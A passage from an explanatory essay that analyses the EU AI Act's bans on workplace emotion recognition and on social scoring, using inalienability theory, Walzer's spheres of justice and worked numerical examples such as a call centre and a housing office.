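The ban covers only software that infers emotions such as unhappiness or anxiety, not software that merely observes a smile or a glance. It also excludes pain and fatigue, which the Act treats as physical states, so an employer may use AI to warn a tired pilot.

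The exceptions for medical and safety uses are narrow. The Commission takes medical use to mean mainly certified medical devices used for therapy, though it also allows tools that assist autistic employees or students. An employer may not use emotion recognition to look for burnout or depression among staff, even to help them. The safety exception covers protecting life and health but not preventing theft or fraud. Even when an exception applies, the employer must show an objective need, look for less intrusive means and use the data for no other purpose.

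The Commission also allows a call centre to use emotion recognition to train an employee, a use that the Act's text does not mention. The results must not reach the people responsible for personnel decisions or affect the employee's assessment or promotion.

Two limits of the ban are open to dispute. The first is the kind of data it covers. Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data, but the Commission confines the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions, posture and typing rhythm. Software that infers a worker's mood from the words in her emails would therefore be allowed under the ban. Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, objects to rules of this kind because an applicant whom software labels emotionally unstable has the same problem whether the label came from a brain signal or from old posts online. The second is whether the ban covers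 intentions. The Commission says it does, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the Article mentions only emotions. This dispute may determine whether the ban covers a system that claims to detect whether an applicant means to deceive the interviewer.

California has passed a similar law, AB 1883. It bars employers from using AI surveillance tools that infer emotional states or collect data from the nervous system, but exempts some work under federal law or contracts, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of $500 per violation, according to Actu Alt Plus' *IA et émotions au travail* (2026).

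### Unreliable software and unequal power

Recital 44 of the Act gives two reasons for the ban. The first is that the technology works badly. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person does so differently at different times. According to the recital, the technology therefore has "limited reliability", a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. The second is that emotion recognition is intrusive and that workers and students are in a weak position. It is hard for them to object because an employer can dismiss a worker and a school can fail a student.

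The difference between these reasons matters if the technology improves. A system that read feelings from a face almost without error would rarely mislabel a concentrating employee as hostile. But an employer could use it to learn that an employee resents her manager, and act on that. Horiuchi likewise treats inaccurate inference and the coercive use of accurate inference as separate problems. Discrimination, which the recital also mentions, can come from either. Software may misread some ethnic groups more than others, or it may correctly identify a depressed employee whom the employer then passes over.

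Unreliability also does not explain the ban's scope well. The software reads a customer's face no better than a cashier's, but a shop may use it on the customer. The Act also allows its use for safety, which would make little sense if the technology did not work. Limiting the ban to work and education makes sense if the main concern is power, and the recital refers to the imbalance of power in those settings.

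### How accurate the software is

Recent evidence supports the recital's doubts about reading faces, with some exceptions. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), 20 people each held two conversations with an Alexa voice assistant and then reported how they had felt. Software that read their faces matched their reports 23.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. It mostly labelled people who said they were happy, calm or attentive as disgusted or angry. The researchers attribute this to a "poker face" effect, since people often look stern when they concentrate. Office workers concentrate for much of the day, so the software would likely misread them in the same way.

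A generative AI system that analysed what the participants had said did better. Its answers matched theirs 45% of the time, even though it chose from a longer list of emotions. If that result holds more widely, then by limiting the ban to biometric data, the Commission permits a more accurate method than the one it forbids.

People's faces sometimes don't show what they feel. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), researchers analysed the faces of 24 people during the most uncomfortable part of an automated drive, when a pedestrian crossed in front of the vehicle. The software classified 15 of them as neutral throughout. The researchers checked the footage and found that it had not missed any visible reaction. Better facial analysis could not have detected any discomfort in those 15 people, although a program that also used heart rate or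 voice might have.

Other results are more favourable, especially for pleasant feelings. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* compared scores from a commercial program called FaceReader with people's own reports in two groups. In one group, the correlation was 0.87 for happiness (1 would be a perfect match), 0.60 for anger and 0.55 for sadness. The program's measure of how aroused people were did not correlate significantly with their own reports in either group. *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* also reports a strong match for joy, but none for sadness.

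AI already outperforms people on some tests of reading faces. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025) compared GPT-4o with 17,680 people on a standard test of naming emotions from photographs of eyes, and GPT-4o scored higher than individuals did. However, the test's correct answers are agreed labels, which may differ from what the person in the photograph felt. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (May 2026) reports that AI judged this from faces and head movements much more accurately than human interviewers did. If interviewers are bad at spotting lies, the software could beat them and still be unreliable, but a company choosing between the two might prefer it anyway.

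The longest test of emotion recognition in a real workplace took place at a Chinese technology company. *WELD* (Sun, 2025) analyses 30 months of readings from four ceiling cameras that covered 49 consenting employees. The software gave anger an average probability of 19%, about four times what Sun expected from standard Western collections of faces. Sun concludes that the software misreads neutral Asian faces as angry. An employer who trusted the readings would have thought the staff unusually angry. Nobody surveyed the employees about their feelings, so some of the irritation may have been real.

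Sun also used each person's first 30 days of readings to try to predict who would leave the company. The model scored 0.79 on a common measure where 0.5 is chance. Sun traced most of this to a statistical flaw in which the model had learned to recognise people with short careers at the company. A method that corrected for the flaw scored 0.52.

Today's face-reading software is unreliable, which is a good reason for employers to keep it out of personnel decisions for now. But a permanent ban needs a reason that would still apply if the software became reliable, and the theory of inalienable rights offers several.

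### Three ways to protect an interest

The theory starts from Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), an article on property and accident law. When people's interests conflict, the law must first decide whose interest wins, for example whether one neighbour may make noise or the other may have quiet. The winner holds what Calabresi and Melamed call an *entitlement*. The law must then decide how to protect it, and they distinguish three kinds of rule for doing so.

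Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants an entitlement must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. Houses are normally sold this way. Under a *liability rule*, others may take or destroy the entitlement without permission if they pay a price set by a court or another public body. For example, a driver who injures a pedestrian pays damages without having agreed on a price beforehand. An *inalienability rule* forbids the sale even when buyer and seller both want it, as with the ban on selling oneself into slavery. All three rules can apply to the same entitlement. The owner of a house may sell it, the state may take it for a road and pay compensation, and the law will not enforce a sale that the owner agreed to when drunk.

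The entitlement here is a worker's or student's protection against having their employer or school infer their feelings. Under a property rule, an employer could monitor anyone who agreed, at whatever price they settled on. Under a liability rule, it could monitor everyone and pay compensation at an official rate. Article 5(1)(f) is an inalienability rule, so workers and students cannot waive the protection, and the penalty falls on the employer, not on a worker who agrees to be monitored.

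This protection is unusually strong because it forbids free permission as well as sale. Most people may give away a kidney but not sell it, whereas a worker may not agree to emotion monitoring even without payment, unless the training allowance or one of the exceptions applies. Under the Act, signing a consent form or an employment contract with a waiver clause does not allow the employer to use the system.

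### Reasons to forbid a willing sale

Calabresi and Melamed give several reasons for inalienability rules, and most of them apply to emotion monitoring to some degree.

Selling a right may harm people outside the sale. "Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability" gives the example of a landowner who harms all the neighbours by selling to a polluter. The neighbours could in theory pay the owner not to sell, but with so many of them, each would prefer to let the others pay. If the pollution clearly does more harm than good, banning the sale is simpler than calculating a price for it. When a worker agrees to monitoring, their colleagues are in the same position as the neighbours.

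A person may be distressed that anyone sells a kidney, even a stranger. Calabresi and Melamed call this kind of harm to others a *moralism*. They think the state must either ignore moralisms or forbid the sale, because nobody can price them objectively. Many people would likewise find it degrading for a company to read its cashiers' feelings all day. Their distress is a real harm, but if distress at other people's choices were enough for a ban, a majority could forbid almost anything it disliked.

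People sometimes also want the law to protect them from their own weaker moments. Calabresi and Melamed call this *self-paternalism* and compare it to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast before the Sirens sang. A worker might support a ban today because she knows she would consent to monitoring when her rent is due. *True paternalism* goes further, because others decide that they know better than the worker what is good for her. The law routinely treats children this way, so a ban on monitoring pupils needs little more defence on this ground. Paternalism is harder to defend for a nurse, an engineer or the adult university students whom Article 5(1)(f) also covers.

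The last reason to ban a sale is distribution, since a ban makes some people richer and others poorer. Calabresi and Melamed warn that this may be the real motive for a ban that supporters defend on other grounds. A ban on emotion monitoring favours workers who would score badly over those who would score well, and favours workers as a group if monitoring would mostly help employers.

### What Radin adds

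These reasons treat a protection as something separate from its owner, like land. The American legal scholar Margaret Radin thought this was wrong for some things, whereas Michael Walzer's theory of blocked exchanges is about which goods money should be able to buy. Radin's *Market-Inalienability* (1987) distinguishes *fungible* things, which money can replace without loss to the owner, from *personal* ones, which are bound up with who someone is, such as their work, friendships, moral commitments and bodily integrity. She argues that treating personal things as goods with a price reflects a poorer idea of what a person is. She also describes workers who come to see their own labour as a commodity and so separate their daily life from their sense of themselves.

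Feelings are a plausible addition to her list. A worker whose employer pays for access to them has a reason to manage them as a product. *Human-centered digital ecosystem* warns of "forced emotional labor" among healthcare workers who feel they must show expressions that an algorithm will accept. Workers will perform for an inaccurate system as readily as for an accurate one. The ban protects the privacy of feelings much better than it protects people from having to act them out, because that pressure can exist without software that infers emotions. Under the Commission's guidelines, an employer may count smiles, and workers who know this will smile.

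Radin thinks that banning the sale of something takes more justification than calling it personal. Two of the arguments she considers are relevant to emotion monitoring. One, the *prophylactic argument*, is that people rarely sell certain things unless someone or something forces them to. If an official cannot tell the free sales from the forced ones, banning them all may protect freedom best. Applied to emotion monitoring, the argument is that an employee who lets her employer read her feelings probably felt unable to refuse, and that an inspector could not tell which employees were exceptions.

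The *domino theory* is that some things cannot exist in both sold and unsold forms. On this view, once blood has a market price, a donor gives the equivalent of fifty dollars instead of life or health, and giving loses its point. Radin doubts that this must happen, since many people value their homes for reasons other than money even though houses have prices. She would judge the risk case by case, and she thinks it is serious for the sale of babies, because every child might grow up wondering how much they would have sold for.

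Both arguments face what Radin calls the *double bind*. Desperate people sell personal things because their other options are worse. Permitting the sale may deepen their oppression, but forbidding it leaves them just as poor, with one fewer option. A ban may also mainly benefit people comfortable enough to worry about the general quality of life. Radin answers that justice then requires changing the sellers' circumstances by redistributing wealth and power. Until that happens, lawmakers must choose the less harmful rule for each thing. They may also choose *incomplete commodification*, which permits a sale but restricts the market around it. For prostitution, for example, Radin would decriminalise the sale but prohibit pimping and recruitment.

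The double bind is less severe for emotion monitoring than for prostitution. A worker who may not accept monitoring in exchange for extra pay keeps her job and loses only that supplement. But the ban still harms some people. An applicant with a criminal record might badly want to prove that he stays calm under provocation, and the ban stops him from using emotion monitoring to prove it to an employer who assumes the worst.

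Few employers would offer a separate payment. They would put the permission in the contract that every new employee signs. Radin extended her argument to such terms in *From Babyselling to Boilerplate* (2017), where she says that firms use fine print to remove rights that should stay out of the market. She is concerned there with waiving a right, which is closer to Article 5(1)(f) than selling one is.

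### An offer of €100 a month

A worked example shows how one worker's consent can harm the others. A call centre has five employees. They would score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 100 for how calm they feel with angry callers, and each knows roughly what their own score would be. The employer knows only the average, which is 50. It pays each employee a monthly bonus of €5 for every point it believes they would score, so all five receive €250.

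The employer now offers €100 a month to anyone who accepts emotion monitoring. Each employee would want €140 to put up with it, so the payment alone would persuade nobody. But the calmest employee would also reveal a score of 90, which would raise her bonus by €200 to €450. Adding the €100 payment and subtracting the €140 leaves her €160 better off, so she accepts.

Her four colleagues have signed nothing and work as before. But the employer can now calculate that they average 40, and it cuts their bonuses to €200. Together they lose €200 a month, which is more than she gained.

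The employee with a score of 70 now gets €200 if he refuses. If he accepts, he gets a €350 bonus and the €100, less the €140, which is worth €310 to him. He accepts too, and the average score of the other three falls to 30. The same reasoning then persuades the next two to accept.

| Score | Value to the employee before the offer | Accepts monitoring? | Value afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
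| 90 | €250 | Yes | €410 | +€160 |
| 70 | €250 | Yes | €310 | +€60 |
| 50 | €250 | Yes | €210 | −€40 |
| 30 | €250 | Yes | €110 | −€140 |
| 10 | €250 | No | €50 | −€200 |

Economists call this process *unravelling*. Two employees accept freely and end up worse off than if the employer had never made the offer. The last employee never accepts, but the employer can deduce the score of 10 because only one person is left. Together, the employees lose €160 a month.

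The result depends on the assumptions. If each employee wanted more than €300 to accept monitoring, nobody would be the first to sign. The employer learns less from a refusal if it knows that some calm people refuse on principle. The result also requires the employer to use the scores. At the company Sun studied, employees could decline each year, and Sun reports no documented or perceived adverse consequences for those who did. That is some evidence that refusal can be safe, although an employee who misses a promotion may never learn why.

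Greater accuracy also works against the worker, because it lets an employer infer more from a refusal. If a system guesses at random, an employer learns nothing about the workers who accept it, and so can't reasonably conclude anything about those who refuse. Improving the system would therefore remove the recital's objection about reliability but strengthen its objection about power.

As in Radin's domino theory, one sale changes the position of everyone who has not sold. In her theory this happens because a price changes what a thing means, whereas here it happens because the employer draws a reasonable conclusion from who has refused. The example is closer to Calabresi and Melamed's polluter, with the four colleagues in the position of the neighbours.

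### Whether the ban is paternalistic

The employee who scores 90 has a fair complaint. She is an adult, she understands the offer, and the ban costs her €160 a month. If the only reason for the ban were that monitoring is bad for her, she could reply that she is the better judge of that.

The usual answer is that the ban protects the people who refuse. In the example this is correct, because without the ban her colleagues cannot keep both their privacy and their bonuses. She may waive her own protection but not theirs. This answer holds even if some people can validly consent to facial surveillance.

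But on its own, this answer would also justify bans that hardly anyone wants. An applicant who lists a degree makes applicants without one look worse, and an employee who volunteers for a typing test casts doubt on colleagues who decline it. Hardly anyone would ban either for this reason, so defenders of the ban on emotion recognition need to explain why feelings are different. They have two reasonable ways to do so.

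Supporters of a ban on emotion recognition at work can distinguish it from a typing test in two ways. The first is that the employer has a less intrusive way to learn what it needs. A call centre can listen to how an employee treats callers, and if she is polite and solves their problems, her private irritation is not the employer's business. A typing test measures the work itself. The second is Radin's argument that feelings belong to the person in a way that typing speed does not. The first argument is easier to check and does not require anyone to accept a theory of personhood. It is weaker for jobs in which the feeling itself matters, such as those where sudden panic could kill someone, but the safety exception may apply there.

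The answer also does not apply when there are no colleagues to protect. A family whose only employee is a nanny could offer her €100 a month to waive the protection without affecting anyone else it employs. If she accepted, other nannies might face the same demand at their next interview, but that effect is more remote. Here the case for the ban rests mostly on her weak position, and a critic may reasonably call the ban paternalistic.

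Students who refuse can face worse harm than a lost bonus. If a university offered emotion monitoring during exams as a voluntary way to prove honesty, a student who declined would look like a cheat.

### A right to change one's mind

A milder rule might avoid both the paternalism and the pressure. In *Limited Inalienability Rules*, Porat and Sugarman (2019) propose that the law should sometimes let people transfer an entitlement but also let them take it back later without penalty if they return the payment. Nobody can make them sign away this right to withdraw. Their main example is a surrogate mother who may charge a market fee but can cancel the arrangement up to a certain point.

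Porat and Sugarman argue that this answers most of the usual worries. The surrogate learns what pregnancy is like before her consent becomes final. The couple has a reason to inform her fully and to choose someone who is sure of her decision, because they would be hurt most if she changed her mind late. They would also probably pay her more, to make cancellation less likely. She keeps control of her body. Porat and Sugarman accept that the rule can harm the couple, who may lose the child they were expecting.

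An employee under this rule could accept the €100, try monitoring for a month and then stop it by returning the payment. Sun's company came close to this. Its employees renewed their consent each year and could revoke it at any time, even after leaving the company. The rule is a good response to the worry that workers do not know what they are agreeing to.

Limited inalienability protects people from regretting their own choices, but it does much less for their colleagues. The strongest argument for Article 5(1)(f) concerns how people are affected by the choices of others. In the call centre, the employee with a score of 90 does not want to withdraw, so the others still lose their bonuses. Anyone who does withdraw sends a signal, because the employer will wonder what changed that month. The employer also remembers what it has learned, even if it deletes the data.

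### Applying the three tests

The ban has exceptions for medical and safety purposes, but not for higher productivity, less theft or happier staff, however large the gain. Gasiola and colleagues treated these exceptions as proof that the legislator had weighed the intrusion against its purpose. The Commission's requirement that safety monitoring be necessary and proportionate supports their view. The medical exception fits that view less well when a device helps an autistic employee understand colleagues, because the employee benefits from it and nobody uses it to control her.

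Under the Act's wording, no safeguard lifts the ban. The Commission's allowance for training nevertheless works as a safeguard, and it removes the cause of the harm in the call centre, where employees lose money only because their scores affect their pay. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards* collects other proposals, such as monitoring groups instead of individuals and making participation voluntary. Group monitoring would hide individual scores if the group were large enough, but voluntary participation fails in the call centre example. The objection to these safeguards is that workers must trust the employer to keep the results from their managers, and they usually cannot check. If they could check, the concern about power would justify a narrower ban than the present one.

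A worker cannot waive the ban, and neither can her trade union, because the Act lets collective agreements add to workers' protection but not reduce it. The harm to colleagues does not quite justify restricting the union too. If the five employees negotiated together, they could take everyone's losses into account. They would reject bonuses of €100 each, because monitoring all five would cost them €140 each. At €150 they would gain as a group and could share the bonuses so that nobody lost. A legislator concerned only with those who refuse could therefore let the whole workforce sell the protection by agreement. Forbidding this too requires either Radin's view that feelings should not be for sale or a well-founded doubt that most workforces can bargain with their employer on equal terms.

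## Social scoring and blocked exchanges

Social scoring means rating a person's conduct or character and using the rating to decide how to treat them. The ban on emotion recognition at work keeps employers from learning something new about their staff, but social scoring often begins with facts that an organisation already holds for a good reason, such as a library's list of overdue books or a bank's record of late payments. The objection is that these facts then affect whether someone gets a flat or a job. The political philosopher Michael Walzer's theory in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) explains this objection well, although he was mostly concerned with money.

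### What Article 5(1)(c) forbids

Article 5(1)(c) of the EU AI Act applies only if a practice meets several conditions at once. Someone must sell or use an AI system that evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time. The system must rely on their social behaviour, or on personal characteristics that it knows, infers or predicts. The score must also lead, or be capable of leading, to at least one of two kinds of bad treatment:

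- *Out-of-context treatment*: people fare worse in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from.
- *Disproportionate treatment*: people fare worse in a way that is unjustified, or too severe for what they did.

The other conditions exclude very little. According to the European Commission, a score can be a number, a ranking or a label. Social behaviour includes volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules, and personal characteristics range from health to type of car. In *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*, the legal scholar Genicot finds it hard to imagine an AI-based score of an individual outside this definition. In his view, a score becomes "social" through its use, so the same score can be lawful for a bank to use but unlawful for an employer.

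"Treatment" is a broad term too. An authority treats people unfavourably if it singles them out for a fraud inspection, even if the inspection does them no harm. Rewards can also count, because priority for one family on a housing list means a longer wait for another. The score need not be the only cause of the treatment, but it must play a sufficiently important role. An organisation can also break the ban by using a score that another organisation produced. The ban does not cover a driver's average passenger rating, unless an AI system combines it with other information to evaluate the driver.

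The final text of the social scoring ban covers private bodies as well as public authorities. One of the Commission's examples is a life insurer that obtains customers' spending data from a bank and uses it to refuse them coverage or raise their premiums. The Commission's 2021 proposal applied only to public authorities and those acting for them, and some summaries still describe the ban this way. For example, Agent Liability EU, a compliance guide, wrongly states that it "is limited to public authorities".

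### Walzer's spheres

Walzer holds that each good has a *social meaning*, a society's shared understanding of what the good is and what it is for, and that this meaning determines how to distribute it fairly. *Spheres of Influence* (Wicks, Werhane and colleagues, 2020) describes three of his principles of distribution: free exchange, desert and need. In a modern democracy, free exchange suits cars and paintings, desert suits prizes, and need suits welfare. Each good and its principle make up a *sphere*.

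Walzer worries less about inequality within a sphere than about *dominance*, where people who have one good can use it to get the others. A rich woman may own a better car than her neighbours. If her money also buys her a lighter sentence, a seat in parliament and an operation ahead of sicker patients, it has become dominant. Walzer's rule is that nobody should receive a good just because they have another one, unless the meaning of the good they receive gives a reason for it.

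*Blocked exchanges* put this rule into practice by forbidding certain trades. Arneson's *On complex equality* lists votes, school places and jury verdicts among the things that law or custom should keep off the market, even though people might want to trade them. Walzer's examples include the American Civil War draft, in which a man could pay $300 to avoid serving in the Union army. The objection to that trade does not depend on the price. A blocked exchange stops people from using one kind of good to buy another, whereas an inalienability rule protects something that belongs to the seller.

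If enough of these blocks hold, a society reaches what Walzer calls *complex equality*. People remain unequal within each sphere, but someone who fails in business can still be an admired teacher and has the same vote as everyone else.

### A score that works like money

A general social score would be a dominant good. The European Commission imagines a government that rates citizens on their social interactions, online activities, purchases and punctuality in paying bills. People with low scores have less access to public services, pay more for loans, and struggle to travel, rent a flat or find work. Such a score would be worse than money in one respect, because it would leave people no separate sphere in which to do better. A poor man can still be a respected neighbour, but this government would count a man's behaviour as a neighbour towards his score.

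The ban on out-of-context treatment closely follows Walzer's idea. It applies however accurate the score is and however slight the unfavourable treatment. But the test under the Act is where the data came from, rather than what the good is for, as in Walzer. A hospital record, for example, comes from outside housing, yet illness can be a good reason to house someone quickly. The Commission's guidelines narrow this gap by taking into account whether the data have an apparent connection to the purpose of the evaluation.

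The ban on disproportionate treatment depends on degree, unlike a ban on selling votes, which applies at any price. The Commission would compare the severity of the treatment with the seriousness of the behaviour, case by case, in view of the aim. In one of its examples, an agency scores families to find children at risk, and takes some children away after minor lapses such as missed doctors' appointments or traffic fines. Protecting children is a legitimate aim, and a home visit might have been a proportionate response. The ban therefore includes risk management, because the same system can become lawful if the agency responds less severely to the scores.

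Genicot points out that proportionality is hard to apply to modern scoring. Behaviour has a "gravity" if someone can be held responsible for it, as with an unpaid fine. But some lenders also consider how long an applicant spent reading the terms and conditions, or who is in their phone contacts. A refusal based on such a score leaves the applicant worse off, and a court could find it unjustified, even though developers would say that the score predicts repayment and does not punish anyone.

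### A lender and a housing office

Suppose a lender offers loans of €10,000 and loses €6,000 on average when a borrower defaults. Of the borrowers who repaid earlier loans on time, 2% default, which costs the lender an average of €120 per loan. Of those who missed several payments, 15% default, at an average cost of €900. The lender's AI system therefore charges the second group €780 more.

The data come from borrowing and affect only borrowing, so the treatment is not out of context. The extra charge also matches the extra risk. If the lender charged €5,000 more, or refused someone for life over one late payment, the treatment could be disproportionate. The Commission leaves credit scoring outside the ban if the scoring uses relevant financial information and follows consumer protection law.

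A public housing office has 100 flats for 1,000 families and ranks them by overcrowding, illness and homelessness. It then buys software that reads applicants' social media posts and scores their reliability. Suppose the software has found a real pattern, and 8% of people who post insults fall behind with the rent, compared with 4% of everyone else. A family of five living in one room drops from 40th place to 400th because the father insults politicians online. The Act forbids this as out-of-context treatment.

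A correlation with arrears should not be enough to make the posts related to housing, though the office could argue that it is. With enough data, almost any fact about a person predicts a little about the rest of their life, so the ban would then cover only scores that predict nothing, which few organisations want to use. Walzer's theory suggests judging relevance by the reason a good is provided. A city provides public housing because people need homes. A man's opinion of politicians has no bearing on his family's need, and more accurate software would not change that. EU consumer credit law already takes this approach in one field. It forbids lenders to use information from social networks when they assess borrowers, however well it predicts repayment.

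Walzer's theory may be stricter than the Act about other data. An applicant's past rent arrears are housing data, so the Act would probably let the office consider them within reason. Someone who believes that need alone should decide who gets housing would object, because the families in greatest need are often those who could not pay.

If the software didn't use social media posts, it would probably be lawful, and it might not even face the Act's high-risk duties. Respondents to a 2025 consultation told the European Commission that the Act's high-risk list does not clearly cover social housing or tenant screening. So for some systems, the alternative to the ban is general law, such as data protection law, rather than the Act's risk management.

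### A credit score at a job interview

Credit scores were originally for banks, but Genicot reports that landlords, employers and car insurers also began consulting them in countries such as the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The sociologist Akos Rona-Tas calls this "off-label" use, borrowing the term for prescribing a drug to treat a condition it was not approved for. In Genicot's view, Article 5(1)(c) could prohibit such uses in the EU, even if the company that produced the score never intended them. Under the high-risk rules alone, hiring by credit score might count only as a foreseeable misuse, whose risks the provider would have to reduce.

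Whether the ban should apply depends on the job. A warehouse worker loses his job, misses three loan payments and applies to another warehouse, where an AI system rejects him for his low credit score. The missed payments now keep him from getting the job he needs to repay the loan. This is dominance in Walzer's sense, because a failure in one sphere has caused a failure in another where it is irrelevant.

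A bank that hires someone to move clients' money unsupervised has a better argument. Heavy debts could tempt that person to steal, so their finances are relevant to this job. The same argument is weaker for a shop hiring a cashier.

An employer might also argue that people who pay their debts are conscientious, and that every job needs conscientious people. The historian Josh Lauer, whom Genicot cites, says lenders have long thought of creditworthiness as a moral quality. This argument would make the credit score relevant to every job, tenancy and insurance policy, and so turn it into a general social score. A reasonable rule would let employers consider specific financial facts for specific duties, but not use a credit score to judge character. Even the bank would learn more by asking about debts than from a score that mixes them with other things.

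### Meanings that people dispute

These judgements depend on what a job or a public flat is for, and people disagree about that. In *The Limits of Complex Equality*, Mullenix (1984) objects that Walzer's belief in shared meanings takes too little account of social diversity and gives no clear method for resolving conflict. People disagree about medicine, for example. Ronald Dworkin, reviewing Walzer's book in The New York Review of Books, reported Walzer's view that part of the social meaning of medicine, "for us", is that it should not go to whoever can pay most. Yet many Americans bought medical care privately and saw nothing wrong with it. Walzer replied in the same magazine, conceding that the boundaries around a good, including what counts as a commodity, will change over time.

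Changes in shared meanings are a bigger problem for a ban than disagreement about them. Some in the credit industry already say that "all data is credit data". If lenders used phone contacts for long enough, borrowers might come to see this as a normal part of applying for a loan, and the practice would then fit the shared meaning it once violated. Similarly, if a society sincerely believed that good citizens deserve better flats, Walzer's theory would give people there little reason to object to a social score.

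Legislation can settle some of these disputes. According to the European Commission's *Recital 31* page, the ban should not affect lawful evaluations that serve a specific purpose, and the Commission relies on sector-specific laws to determine which data are relevant. This gives Mullenix the method she found missing, since a parliament can debate and vote on what belongs in a credit assessment. But a parliament can get it wrong. Waldron (1995), in *Money and Complex Equality*, argues that people should question the meanings of goods, and offers a different explanation of why some monetary transactions are wrong. A ban on general scoring would likewise be more secure with a reason that does not depend on shared meanings. One such reason is that a shared score lets a single failure or mistake follow a person everywhere.

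### Whether a machine may do what a person may do

The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski reject the idea of blocked exchanges. In *Markets Without Limits* (2016), they argue that if people may do something for free, they may also do it for money. On this view, someone who may give away a kidney may sell one, and murder for hire is wrong only because murder itself is wrong. If a market has bad effects, they would change how it works.

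By the same argument, an AI system may do whatever a person may do. A private landlord may ask around about an applicant, read her posts and choose someone more polite. If that is acceptable, there seems to be no reason software should not do it faster and more consistently. If it is unacceptable, the law should stop the landlord as well. Article 5(1)(c) covers only AI systems, so a housing officer who ranked families by hand after reading their posts would not break it, although she might break other laws.

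For the public housing office, this argument supports a wider ban. Under Walzer's theory, the officer should ignore the father's insults whether she reads them herself or gets a score from software. The argument is a stronger objection to the ban where people are free to judge each other as they like, as private landlords and neighbours often are. There, a defender of the ban has to show that a shared score has an effect that many separate opinions do not.

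Sharing a score can concentrate wrongful refusals on the same people, even when the error rate stays the same. Suppose a town has five landlords, each of whom wrongly refuses one reliable applicant in ten, and 1,000 reliable applicants apply to all five. If the landlords judge separately and their mistakes are unrelated, they make 500 wrongful refusals in total (1,000 × 5 × 0.1). The chance that all five refuse a given applicant is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, so almost certainly every applicant gets an offer. If all five instead rely on a single score with the same error rate, they still make 500 wrongful refusals, but these all fall on the same 100 people, who get no offers.

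| | Separate judgements | One shared score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 500 | 500 |
| Reliable applicants refused by every landlord (expected) | 0.01 | 100 |

Real landlords' mistakes are related. If all five distrust foreigners, a foreign applicant may find no home even if no score exists, and gossip in a small town can shut someone out in the same way. A score may even help a newcomer whom nobody can vouch for, and a database entry is easier to correct than a rumour. But people forget rumours, and someone with a bad reputation can move away. A permanent score could still count a late payment at age 20 against someone who is 50.

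Brennan and Jaworski could answer that the law should fix these features and leave scoring legal. It could require old entries to be deleted, let people see and challenge their scores, and restrict who may use the scores. These are sensible rules for credit agencies. But an effective restriction on use would end general scoring, because a score that only lenders may use, and only for lending, is no longer general. This answer therefore leads to much the same result as the ban on out-of-context treatment.

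### What China's systems show

Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, defended the ban in 2023 by saying that China uses social scoring to control individuals. His description of China is misleading. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a fragmented system that does not reward or punish every citizen based on a single score. Many of the national and local schemes check whether companies comply with regulations. Some cities have tried scoring residents, who often volunteer and can earn benefits such as cheaper bus fares. The city of Changsha proposed a project that would give people points for donating blood and deduct points for traffic violations, according to Genicot.

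The harshest measure against individuals is a court blacklist of people who evade judgments against them. They may not fly, take high-speed trains, stay in luxury hotels or send their children to expensive private schools. These penalties extend across several spheres, and the school rule makes children suffer for a parent's debt. But the blacklist enforces court judgments rather than rating people's general conduct, so it is weak evidence of what a general score would do.

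In the Netherlands, automated risk profiling contributed to disproportionate action against families who received childcare benefits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission gives a similar case as an example of prohibited scoring, in which a tax authority uses criteria such as low income and dual nationality, stops families' benefits and drives many into debt. A Dutch court ruled in 2020 that SyRI, another risk-scoring system, was unlawful. Poland abandoned a system for profiling unemployed people after a ruling that it was unconstitutional.

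These cases show that scoring can do serious harm in a democracy, and that courts could stop some of it before the AI Act existed, but only after people had been scored. It is not yet known whether the Act's ban will work better. The ban had applied for over a year by March 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action under it.

### What would lift the ban

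Large benefits would not excuse out-of-context treatment, at least if "unrelated" means what Walzer's theory suggests. On that reading, the housing office could not defend its use of social media by showing that rent arrears had fallen. If "unrelated" only meant "not predictive", the same evidence might be enough to make the practice lawful. The test for disproportionate treatment takes benefits into account more openly, because whether a treatment is justified depends partly on what it achieves.

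The European Commission says that appropriate safeguards will help a system avoid the ban. It also expects providers and deployers to show, if an authority checks, that their data are related to the context and that any bad treatment is justified and proportionate. In borderline cases, the ban therefore works like a demanding form of risk management. But more accurate software or a human reviewer would not help the housing office, which would have to stop using the posts.

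The Heinrich Böll Foundation objects to state scoring for a reason that no safeguard would remove. Even if officials kept the scores secret and never abused them, the state would be telling people whether they were good or bad citizens, which the foundation considers patronising and stigmatising. Commenting on the 2021 draft, it doubted that the ban should extend to private companies, since people should be free to use a rating app if they can refuse without unacceptable consequences. Its example was Peeple, an app for rating other people's personal, professional and romantic qualities. But Peeple originally let users rate people without asking them, so only the raters had chosen to take part.

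Article 5(1)(c) has no exception for consent. This is reasonable when the score affects homes or jobs, because people who refused a score would come under suspicion, like the call-centre employees who refused emotion monitoring. The lack of an exception is harder to justify for small rewards. Suppose a city, with residents' consent, used an AI system to score their volunteering and gave those with high scores a cheaper bus pass. Volunteering has little to do with buses, and everyone else would pay more, so the scheme could count as out-of-context treatment. The Commission allows an online shop to give loyal customers faster refunds, partly because other customers keep the standard service, but in that case the data and the reward both come from shopping. The discount would not make volunteering a dominant good, and Walzer's theory gives no strong reason to forbid the scheme. An exception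 for voluntary schemes with minor rewards would fit the purpose of the ban better, as long as nobody could use the scores for anything else.

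## Autonomous weapons and human dignity

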